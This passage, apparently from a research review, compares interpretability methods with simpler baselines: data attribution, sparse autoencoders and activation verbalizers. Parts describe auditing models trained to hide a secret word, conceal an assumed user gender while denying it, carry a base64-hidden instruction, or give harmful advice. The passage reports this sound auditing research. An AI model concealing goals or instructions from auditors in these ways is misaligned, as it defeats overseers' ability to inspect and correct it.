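*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) helps explain why influence methods lose to BM25. Its benchmark trained a language model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same word. TRAK, an influence method, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10% when each had fifty. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the query's format reduced this to almost nothing. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a unique name that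 appeared in both the query and the right documents.

Yu and colleagues traced the failures to two design choices. The usual loss multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. Once the model has learned a fact and p is 0.99, the gradient of the token that states the fact is multiplied by 0.01. The methods then average over the whole document, which dilutes the signal further. In one setting with fifty documents per fact, a simple comparison of gradients found 1% of the right documents. Changing the loss to remove the factor raised this to 35%, keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 30%, and doing both raised it to 100%, which keyword search can at best equal. The gradients contained the necessary information, but the standard method did not extract it.

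Finding the documents that state a fact is different from finding those that caused the model to learn it. If fifty documents state where Marie Curie was born, removing one may not change what the model learns. A document can also help a model learn something without containing it, and a keyword search would miss that document. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models learned phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from related constructions, after researchers had removed every direct example from the training data.

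Influence methods look better when researchers measure the effect on the model. In *DATE-LM*, removing the documents these methods selected caused the largest changes in the model's factual predictions. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) compares its own gradient method with TrackStar, BM25 and randomly chosen training text by their effect on the model's loss, and reports that its own did best. Yu and colleagues also retrained models to test their new loss, which improved the results of three influence methods by up to 4.9 times.

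Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more controlled test in November 2026. They trained pairs of small language models, one on a full set of texts and one on the same set without any sentence containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. When only the first model learned the pattern or fact, they checked whether influence methods ranked the removed sentences highly. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but some did not contain the pattern or fact. Some of those may be indirect evidence that the model learned from, and others may be mistakes. Retraining without them would help tell the two apart.

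## Do sparse autoencoder features beat simpler methods?

A probe can only test for a property that a researcher has thought of and has labelled examples of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so its features might reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. But no one has a list of a language model's true concepts to check the features against. Much of the early evidence for SAEs therefore came from testing how well short descriptions of features predicted when those features would be active. Since 2025, several groups have compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, and the simpler methods have usually done as well or better.

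### From activations to descriptions

An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a direction that belongs to that feature and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises feature activity. Suppose λ is 0.1, and using one more feature at strength 2 would reduce the error by 0.5 but add only 0.2 to the penalty. The SAE then learns to use the feature. If the feature reduced the error by only 0.1, the added penalty would be larger than the reduction, and the SAE would learn not to use it. Some newer designs limit the number of active features instead. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse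 Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activation vectors of 2,304 numbers.

Nothing in the formula refers to concepts, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to. Korznikov and colleagues used a common procedure:

1. Collect up to 15 passages in which the feature is most active.
2. Have a language model read them and write a short description, such as "sentiment terms".
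3. Put together 100 test passages, 50 that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't.
4. Give a language model only the description, and have it predict which of the 100 passages activate the feature. The score is its accuracy, so guessing gets 50%.

A description can score highly on this test just by naming a word or a topic. If a feature is active only on "hair", the description "the word 'hair'" gets every passage right, but so would a text search. If a feature is active only on contract clauses that limit liability, the description "legal text" is much too broad, but the language model will make few mistakes with it because few of the 50 random passages will be legal. Test passages from other parts of contracts would expose the problem.

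OpenAI's 2023 work on describing neurons already included a comparison with predictions based on tokens alone. The simplest such predictor is a table of a neuron's average activity on each token. A description that predicts no better than this table has captured nothing about context. OpenAI's scoring method was more detailed than the test above, since it correlated predicted and real activity at each token, but it takes a lot of compute to run on many features.

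### Random networks and random features

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* showed that some attribution maps barely change when a network's weights are random. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tested feature descriptions in the same way. It compared trained Pythia language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters with three random versions of each. One had the model's weights from before training. The other two had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained word embeddings.

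In the largest model, descriptions of features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained network. The gap was wider in the smallest models. A further control kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. High scores apparently depended on each word having a consistent vector, which an untrained network also provides.

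The features themselves differed between the trained and random networks. The researchers used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the features become more abstract. In the random networks, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. The descriptions' average score did not reflect this difference, but a token-based predictor might have revealed it.

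The paper does not claim that SAEs learn nothing from training. In earlier work, description scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. As with attribution maps, the method may also be describing the random networks correctly, since a random network mostly passes on which words it received, and a feature for a single word fits that behavior. The result is therefore a stronger objection to the scores than to the features.

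Korznikov and colleagues then tested the SAEs themselves on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four SAE designs with 3,200 features each. When all the directions were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; one closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, called TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, which is closer to real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

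They then trained SAEs on the activations of real, trained models while holding parts of the SAE at or near random values. In one version the decoder's directions stayed random, and in another the encoder did. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move only as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at least 0.8. Descriptions of the soft-frozen features were 88% accurate, compared with 90% for a fully trained SAE. On a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the city's language, the soft-frozen version matched or beat the fully trained one.

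I don't think this shows that random features are as good as learned ones, because the soft-frozen version can still learn a great deal. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 with some learned direction, whereas two random vectors of this dimension typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen version's encoder, which determines when each feature is active, is also fully trained. Freezing the encoder is the stricter control for descriptions, and with it, only about 30% of features had descriptions scoring above 0.7. On the editing test, the two fully frozen versions scored about 0.6, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the fully trained SAE.

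There is stronger evidence against one common test, which measures whether a single feature can identify a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. In one comparison, the fully trained SAE scored 70% and the version with a random encoder scored 65%, where chance is 50%. With tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by luck.

### Probing with SAE features

SAE features can't contain information that the activations lack, by the data-processing inequality, but they could make a concept easier to learn. If a few features correspond to the concept, a probe that uses only those should need fewer examples and be less likely to fit noise.

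Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse autoencoder features with simpler methods on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression on the features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained directly on the model's activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

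The researchers imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data, then compared test scores with and without SAE probes among the methods. Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score would have favoured SAEs by luck. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner with access to SAE probes chose one for 14 of the 113 datasets, which slightly lowered the average test score.

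They had expected SAEs to help more in four difficult conditions:

- **Little data.** The probes had between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Unbalanced classes.** Between 5% and 95% of the examples were positive.
- **Wrong labels.** The researchers flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Changed test data.** On eight datasets the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance because they were in another language.

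SAE probes gave no average improvement in the first three conditions, and in the fourth they often generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression. One failure involved a feature misleadingly described as "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 on French translations of the test sentences because the feature was not active on the French phrase.

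The strength of the baseline also changed the result. An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues had found a small advantage for SAE probes that combine features from every token in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% when they used only the last token. But the baseline probes still used only the last token. When those probes also combined tokens, SAE probes won on only 8.7% of datasets.

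All of these baselines use activations, so the study doesn't show whether either kind of probe outperforms a classifier that uses only the text. In one dataset, where the task was to tell human writing from ChatGPT's, the text alone was clearly enough to do better than chance. A single SAE feature that responds mostly to punctuation got an AUROC of 0.82, and the researchers found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

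### Detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did include a text baseline. They took concepts from published descriptions of SAE features, 500 for each of four layers in two Gemma-2 models, and had a language model write passages with and without each concept. The first task was to detect the concept in a passage. Some test passages used a related word in a different sense, so that recognising the topic would not be enough.

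The second task was steering, which means making a model write about a concept regardless of what the user asks. Steering with an SAE means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the score zero. The prompting baseline was an instruction to the model to include the concept.

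| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
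| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

One of the simplest white-box methods is to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. This difference beat the SAEs on both tasks. On detection, most of the SAEs' deficit came from their descriptions. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and used labelled examples to choose a feature, the SAEs' AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a word-count classifier trained on the same examples reached 0.914. The language model that wrote the passages probably used characteristic words for each concept, so this test can barely show whether any method detects more than vocabulary.

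Word counts can't explain the steering results, because steering tests whether changing the activations changes what the model writes. The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering, so a direction that detects a concept may be of little use for controlling it.

Jørgensen and Hansen later objected that prompting is an unfair baseline, because developers train chatbots to follow instructions. Their objection matters when testing whether SAE features correspond to concepts the model uses, but not to someone who only wants the model to write about a given subject, since prompting is easier and works better for that.

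### Describing a feature by its effect

Part of the problem is that features are usually described by what activates them, not by how they affect the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives two examples from Gemma-2. One feature is active on the word "primary", but amplifying it makes the model repeat "school", as if it were completing "primary school". Another is not most active on forms of the word "hair", but amplifying it makes the model write about a girl's hair. A description based on activating passages would mislead anyone who tried to steer with either feature.

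*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) introduced two ways of describing features by their effects. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for each token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the feature should make more likely. Unlike the usual method, this doesn't require searching a large collection of text for passages that activate the feature. The paper also proposes testing every description on both what activates the feature and what the feature does to the output. Combining the new methods with the usual one gave the best results on both tests.

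For features that respond to particular words, the model's weights can supply the whole description. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a feed-forward step instead of reconstructing activations. They used the weights to list the words that should activate a feature, then ran the model and kept only those that activated it. They report that, for features that don't depend on context, these lists matched or beat descriptions from existing methods and didn't need a language model to write them.

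Descriptions based on output tokens may also work poorly for features in the middle layers. Arad and colleagues gave each feature an input score, for how closely the tokens it promotes match the words that activate it, and an output score, for how much more likely those tokens become when the feature is amplified. Early layers mostly had features with high input scores, and late layers had features with high output scores. In the middle layers both scores were low. Features there may affect the output only through later layers, which a list of promoted tokens would not capture well.

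The output score helps in choosing which features to steer with. Arad and colleagues amplified each feature once on a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and discarded features that did not make their own tokens likely. They then repeated the AxBench steering test on the larger Gemma-2 model.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated with no features discarded | 0.293 | 0.387 |
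| SAE, only features with high output scores | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper describes this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that is measured against AxBench's original scores. Repeating the test without discarding any features already raised the scores, perhaps because the instructions were different. Compared with that repeat, choosing features multiplied the score by 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other. The scores for selected features also leave out every concept whose feature was discarded, while LoRA and prompting were scored on all concepts. The result shows that some SAE features steer well and that a quick test can identify them, but not that an SAE will have a good feature for whatever concept a user needs.

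In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the descriptions with human labels. They ran posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums through Gemma-2 and matched each feature to the user-chosen tag, such as "baseball", that best fitted its activity. On several forums, the features they selected steered the model about as well as LoRA did in AxBench. The comparison is indirect because LoRA was scored on AxBench's own concepts and the tags are simpler. Prompting also did better with the tags and remained ahead overall. But when the judge rated only whether the concept appeared in the answer, most of the gap between SAEs and prompting disappeared.

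They also found that features chosen only because their activity matched a tag were nearly as effective for steering as features that had also passed an output test. This is better evidence for the features than a description score, because steering changed the model's behaviour in line with their labels. However, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour does not give the best steering.

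### Comparing two models

AxBench and the probing tests start from a known concept, which gives supervised methods an advantage. Model diffing is closer to what SAEs are meant for, because the task is to find how two models' behavior differs, for example before and after an update, without knowing what to look for.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for describing how two models' answers differ, one based on a language model and the other on an SAE. Both methods started from the same answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, a clustering algorithm grouped similar differences, and the language model summarised each group. In the SAE method, a separate "reader" model processed all the answers, and an SAE on the reader's activations identified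 the features that were active more often on one model's answers. A language model then turned those features into written hypotheses. Neither method used the internals of the models being compared, so the experiment tests SAE features as a way of analysing text.

The researchers checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. They measured how often each hypothesis applied and, when it did, how often it pointed to the right model. The two methods did about equally well on both measures, and other language models rated their hypotheses as similarly interesting. The results on three pairs of models show how they differed:

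- **A Qwen model trained on risky financial advice.** Both methods found that it gave harmful advice. Only the language model noticed that its answers had become much shorter, with an average of 68 tokens instead of 496. Only the SAE method picked out its preference for aggressive, high-growth strategies.
- **A Gemma model trained to assume that its user is female.** Neither method found the assumption. The researchers checked the answers and found that the model never stated it on these prompts.
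- **Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.** Both methods found that the newer version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed a rise from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers. The language model described this as presenting organised information, and the SAE method as using more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the SAE method explicitly reported an increase in mathematical notation.

The language model's hypotheses were more abstract in all three cases and were usually better supported by the data they came from. The evaluation can't count differences that both methods missed, and it uses language models as judges. Still, it shows that a simple output-only method can compete with SAEs even when nobody specifies the concept in advance.

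### Finding unknown concepts

The best argument for SAEs is that most competing methods require researchers to specify in advance what to look for. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of the supervised methods that outperformed SAEs on AxBench. Kantamneni and colleagues add that a classifier yields only one direction for each task, while an SAE can separate several features that contribute to the task.

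Their own study contains two examples of discovery. The punctuation feature led them to the flaw in the dataset of human and AI writing. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature that responds to bad grammar repeatedly conflicted with the labels, many of which turned out to be wrong. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On those disputed sentences, the single feature matched the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did, although the two were about equally accurate overall.

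The researchers later found both flaws with logistic regression too, by reading the texts where its output was highest or its predictions differed from the labels. An SAE was therefore not necessary, but the researchers used it first, and flaws are easier to find with a baseline when you already know what they are. SAEs also have a practical advantage here, because websites such as Neuronpedia already publish descriptions and examples for many features.

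Kantamneni and colleagues also list three earlier successes. SAE features helped researchers remove a bias from a classifier, find undesirable features in a model of human preferences, and stop a model from writing a certain kind of code. Each study examined a single case, and some used stronger baselines than others.

SAEs could have a clearer advantage in cases like the female-user model, since an SAE on the model's own activations might detect an assumption that never appeared in its answers. Auditing experiments test SAEs in that role, as does Zhong and colleagues' Pando. On artificial data, though, most of the SAE designs recovered little besides the most common directions, so an SAE is likely to miss a goal that affects few of a model's answers. An auditor who finds no feature for such a goal can't conclude that the model doesn't have it.

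## Do descriptions of activations say more than the prompt does?

A verbalizer answers questions about activations in ordinary sentences, so its user doesn't need a set of features or a new probe for each question. But it is also a language model, with knowledge from its own training. Suppose it receives a target model's activations for the words "Eiffel Tower" and answers that the tower is in France. The activations may have contained the country, or they may have contained only the tower's name, which was already in the prompt, and the verbalizer supplied the rest. Li and colleagues designed experiments to tell these cases apart.

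### How activations get into a verbalizer

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe a method that needs no training. To find out what a target's activations contain about the United States, a researcher would:

1. Run the target on a sentence that mentions the United States, and save the activation vector at the word "States" from one layer.
2. Write a new prompt with a placeholder, such as "The largest city in x".
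3. Run the verbalizer, which can be a copy of the target, on the new prompt. At a chosen layer, replace the vector at the placeholder with the saved one.
4. Let the verbalizer continue the text, and count the answer as correct if it contains "New York City".

The verbalizer never receives the original sentence, but its remaining layers process the saved vector and can add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. If the vector encodes only "United States", a verbalizer that has learned American geography can still supply geographic facts about the country.

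Patchscopes did significantly better than probes on six of 12 sets of facts. For example, it named a company's chief executive 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the probe. But half the sets had fewer than 40 examples, which gave the probes little to learn from, and Patchscopes got credit if patching into any of the verbalizer's layers produced the answer. The test also included only facts that the target model had already given when it continued an ordinary text prompt. The same model reading that prompt would therefore have scored 100%, so the test couldn't show any advantage of Patchscopes over text.

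Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, put the saved vector in place of a message and prompted the model to summarise the message. Language models tend to keep writing, so a vector for Mount Everest might produce "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction" even if it encodes only the name. To detect this, they gave each word of a description a relevancy score:

score = P(word | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

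Once the verbalizer has written "Mount Everest", the words "tourist attraction" may be about as likely without the activation as with it, so they score near zero. The score filters out what the verbalizer adds by continuing its own text, but not words recovered from the prompt, because those come from the activation.

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a verbalizer for the task, using conversations in which a system prompt tells the target how to behave, such as to talk like a pirate. They take the target's activations at every token in part of the conversation and insert them into an early layer of the verbalizer, replacing its own vectors. They then ask the verbalizer a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" and adjust its weights to make the right answer more likely. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this training addresses a weakness of Patchscopes,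 whose verbalizer receives vectors unlike those it was trained on. But the training rewards a right answer regardless of how the verbalizer reaches it, so the verbalizer could learn to recover the system prompt from the activations and then answer as anyone who had read the prompt could.

### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues first repeated six fact tasks that earlier papers had used to evaluate verbalizers. They used two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Ministral, each as both target and verbalizer. The input-only baseline was an ordinary copy of the same model reading the text. The table shows the share of answers that contained the right word within 20 tokens. "Tuned" means a verbalizer trained on Pan and colleagues' data.

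| Fact | Llama: tuned | Llama: Patchscopes | Llama: text only | Ministral: tuned | Ministral: Patchscopes | Ministral: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Food's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
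| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On average, the text-only model did as well as the tuned verbalizer for Llama and better for Ministral. With Llama, the tuned verbalizer had a statistically significant lead on both questions about athletes, and the text-only model had a significant lead on foods. The text-only scores may be slightly too low, because a chatbot can use up 20 tokens before it gets to the answer.

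Patchscopes did worst even though it had one attempt for each of the verbalizer's layers, 32 for Llama. Its scores were also unstable. Running the same Llama tests one after another instead of in parallel on several processors raised the average from 0.38 to 0.49.

The question "The official currency of x" doesn't name a country, so a verbalizer has to get the country from the activations. But the country was in the target's prompt, and a verbalizer that knows the country can supply the currency from what it already knows. These tasks therefore can't show whether a verbalizer conveys anything the target added to the prompt.

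Reading the activations also depends on the verbalizer being compatible with the target model. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to verbalize Llama's activations, it scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six tasks, while a Llama verbalizer scored between 0.41 and 0.84 using the same activations.

### Reconstructing the prompt

Verbalizers can work by recovering the prompt only if the activations preserve enough of it. Li and colleagues tested this by training separate networks on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at one of Llama's middle layers. The networks reproduced new texts nearly word for word when given the activations from every token. When they had only the last token's activations, they usually kept the form of the sentence but lost the names, as when "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

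The researchers then gave the reconstructed text, without any activations, to an ordinary Llama. With the reconstructions from every token, Llama averaged 0.64 on the six tasks, the same as the tuned verbalizer. Text inversion is therefore enough to explain that verbalizer's accuracy, though the experiment doesn't show that the verbalizer works this way.

The evidence is weaker for Patchscopes, which uses a single token. Answers based on the better single-token reconstructions averaged about 0.31, against 0.38 for Patchscopes. These answers scored at least as well as Patchscopes on currencies, foods and companies, but much worse on athletes and constellations. Some of Patchscopes' lead probably comes from its many attempts, since it scored at most 0.16 on any task when it read from one layer and patched into one layer.

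### An invented person

A better test uses a fact that only the target has learned and that the prompt doesn't mention. Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a dataset of 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and five favourites, such as a food and a sport. They generated 500 biographies and interviews about each person and trained the target on them. In the test, the target read only a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the verbalizer had to complete "The country of origin for x".

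The table uses one person as an example across the conditions. In the fully fictional version, the researchers also invented the names and answers, and Gravos Brixuna replaces Aziz. The last two rows come from a larger fictional set of 200 people, with Brixuna as an example. Accuracy is for the country question across all the people tested, using Llama.

| What the target learned | What the verbalizer learned | Faithful answer | Tuned | Patchscopes | Text only |
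|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz is from Pakistan | Nothing about these people | Pakistan | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Aziz is from France (shuffled facts) | Nothing about these people | France | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Brixuna is from Veloria | Nothing about these people | Veloria | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Brixuna is from Veloria | Facts about other people in the same fictional world | Veloria | 0.20 | 0.18 | not reported |
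| Nothing about these people | Brixuna is from Veloria | None | 0.12 | 0.24 | not reported |

In the first version, Aziz likes biryani and cricket, so a model can guess his country from his name. The text-only model got 36% of the countries right this way. The tuned verbalizer got 72%, but it had learned to give short answers, and the same guess would explain its success.

Shuffling the facts among the people made such guesses useless, and the tuned verbalizer's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. Its accuracy against the original, unshuffled facts was 94%. For example, the target model had learned that Aziz came from France, but a verbalizer reading its activations would usually have answered "Pakistan".

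Patchscopes seemed to do better on some of the shuffled facts, getting 24% of favourite sports and 27% of board games right. Li and colleagues checked this by giving an ordinary Llama the same number of attempts without any activations. It got 19% on both, so most of Patchscopes' score could come from repeatedly guessing common answers.

Both verbalizers scored zero on all six questions about the fully fictional people. The target had learned many of these facts, since when prompted directly it completed 86% of the countries and 68% of the sports correctly. Tests with Ministral gave the same result.

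These zeros could mean that the verbalizers can't read knowledge they don't share, but there are other possible explanations. A verbalizer that has never encountered the word "Veloria" would have to produce an unfamiliar name from a vector. The target may also not have retrieved Brixuna's country when it read only the name. In the larger fictional set, where each question had at most ten possible answers, a linear probe on the target's activations got only 18–38% right, so the activations may have contained little for a verbalizer to find.

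Li and colleagues next trained the verbalizer on 160 of the 200 fictional people and tested it on the other 40. The tuned verbalizer got 15–33% right, depending on the question, and Patchscopes got 18–47%. They suggest that a verbalizer may need to share the target's knowledge before it can describe that knowledge. But the training also taught the verbalizer the list of possible answers, and guessing from such a short list could account for much of the improvement.

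The final condition provides the strongest evidence against the verbalizers. The verbalizer had learned about the fictional people, but the target was an ordinary Llama that hadn't. The target's activations couldn't contain Brixuna's country, so a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. The tuned verbalizer scored 12–45% and Patchscopes 24–50%. The activations conveyed the name, and the verbalizer supplied the other details from its own training. A user who read "Veloria" in the output would wrongly conclude that the target had learned Brixuna's country.

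The wording of the question can also determine the answer. In one example, the input was about a New Zealand fifty-cent coin, but the question to the tuned verbalizer included the claim that the currency "must be" the shekel, and the verbalizer's answer matched that claim.

Both models in these experiments have only 8 billion parameters, and most of the tests ask for short factual answers. In one exception, the target read a description of a person and the verbalizer had to name the person. The verbalizer gave the full name 15–19% of the time when both models had learned the same shuffled facts, but never when it had learned the unshuffled version. The tuned verbalizers were trained on a single kind of data, so the results may not apply to verbalizers with broader training.

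### Broader training

*Activation Oracles*, published in December 2025, trained verbalizers on about a million examples. Of these, 64,000 were questions about system prompts from Pan and colleagues' data, and 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a review is positive. In the other 600,000, the verbalizer had to predict the words just before or after the tokens that the activations came from. Predicting the earlier words is a form of text inversion, so testing these verbalizers on facts absent from the input is especially important.

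The researchers trained each oracle on the activations of an ordinary model, then applied it to further-trained copies of that model. Because the original PersonaQA data was not public, they made their own shuffled version with 100 people. On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained verbalizer (effectively Patchscopes) to about 14% with the full training data. Accuracy reached 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5, but the additional kinds of training data made no clear difference for that model.

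The paper gives reasons not to expect high scores. The target models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets 50%, so they may not have stored the facts in a form that is easy to read. But Patchscopes is a weak baseline, and some of the 14% could come from the oracle having learned to guess common foods and sports. Running the same oracle on the original model, which never learned about these people, would measure how much of the score comes from such guessing.

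A test with secret words gives stronger evidence. Earlier researchers had trained 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. The oracle read the activations produced by prompts such as "What is the word?" and named the secret 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. If each model has a different word and all of them receive the same prompts, an input-only baseline can score at most one in 20, or 5%. The oracle had never trained on activations from these models, so it couldn't have memorised each model's word. Its score is therefore good evidence that a verbalizer can convey privileged information.

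The other tests in the paper vary in how well they rule out the text:

- **The user's gender.** Some models had learned to assume that the user was male or female and to deny knowing. The oracle identified the assumed gender 97% of the time. As in the secret-word test, it matched or beat the best black-box method, which was to have the model complete a sentence such as "The secret is...".
- **A hidden instruction.** The prompt contained an instruction in base64, a standard encoding that any computer can reverse. The oracle recovered it 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best other white-box method, but a black-box method did better. An input-only baseline that decoded the prompt could also solve this task.
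- **Harmful training.** Six models had learned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model on the same harmless prompt, which largely cancels out the prompt's content. An AI agent using the oracle's descriptions could usually identify the subject of the training. It did about as well as with an existing white-box tool, and slightly better than an agent that could only question the models.

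These results show that Li and colleagues' zeros do not reflect a general limit on verbalizers, but it is still hard to tell where a particular answer came from. Anthropic, the AI company where some of the researchers work, warns in its summary that an oracle might be too expressive. For example, a target's activations might encode several facts about its user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle could draw that conclusion itself and report it as the target's belief. The oracles also tend to answer even when they have little information, because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

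*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still describes text inversion as an obstacle to evaluating oracles. Researchers have since developed stricter tests for oracles and for natural language autoencoders, a related type of verbalizer.

### Can a model explain itself better than another model can?

If a model has privileged access to its own internals, it should describe itself better than an outside model with the same evidence. *Looking Inward* (2024) compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of an output-only baseline, a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. The paper found that models predicted themselves better than the baseline did, and concluded that they can learn about themselves by introspection.

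Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, applied the same idea to internal processes. They trained models to describe what a feature encodes, how changes to the activations affect the output, and which parts of an input influenced an answer. They used existing interpretability methods to produce the correct answers for training and testing. A model trained to explain its own computations generally did better than a different model trained to explain them, even when the other model was considerably more capable.

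The comparison with a more capable model rules out the explanation that the better explainer was just the better language model. But when an explanation is judged by whether it matches an attribution score or a feature description, the match is only as informative as the method that produced that score or description. A model may also find its own vectors easier to read because they are in a familiar format, as when Ministral failed to read activations that Llama could use. That would be a practical advantage, but a copy of the model would have it too, so it would not show that the model observes its own processing as it happens.

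*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a related objection to tests of self-prediction. Two models with different training data or built-in tendencies may differ in how well they predict a set of outputs, and this can look like introspection. A stricter test would compare two copies of one model that differ only in a small amount of later training. The copies could read each other's activations about equally well and would share most of their habits. If each copy still described itself better than the other copy did, a familiar format or a general difference between the models would be an unlikely explanation.

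## How can a test separate internal state from recovered text?

Li and colleagues used invented people to separate the information that a verbalizer gets from a model's internal state from recovered text and the verbalizer's own knowledge. Other groups have since kept the text fixed while changing its context, removed questions answerable from the text alone, run verbalizers without activations, or altered the target model. Current verbalizers have mostly done badly on ordinary models reasoning about a problem, and better on models that researchers have altered.

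### The same words in different contexts

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested the oracles that the *Activation Oracles* researchers had released for two Qwen models. In one test, they wrote 25 pairs of puzzles, each with one complete puzzle and one that lacked necessary information, such as a swimming pool's length and width. In the model's reasoning about both, they found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that gave no sign of whether anything was missing. They gave the oracle the activations from these phrases and asked whether the model lacked information.

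| What the model was processing | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|
| Complete puzzle, with its own reasoning | 59% |
| Incomplete puzzle, with its own reasoning | 78% |
| Incomplete puzzle, with the phrase copied from the complete version | 57% |

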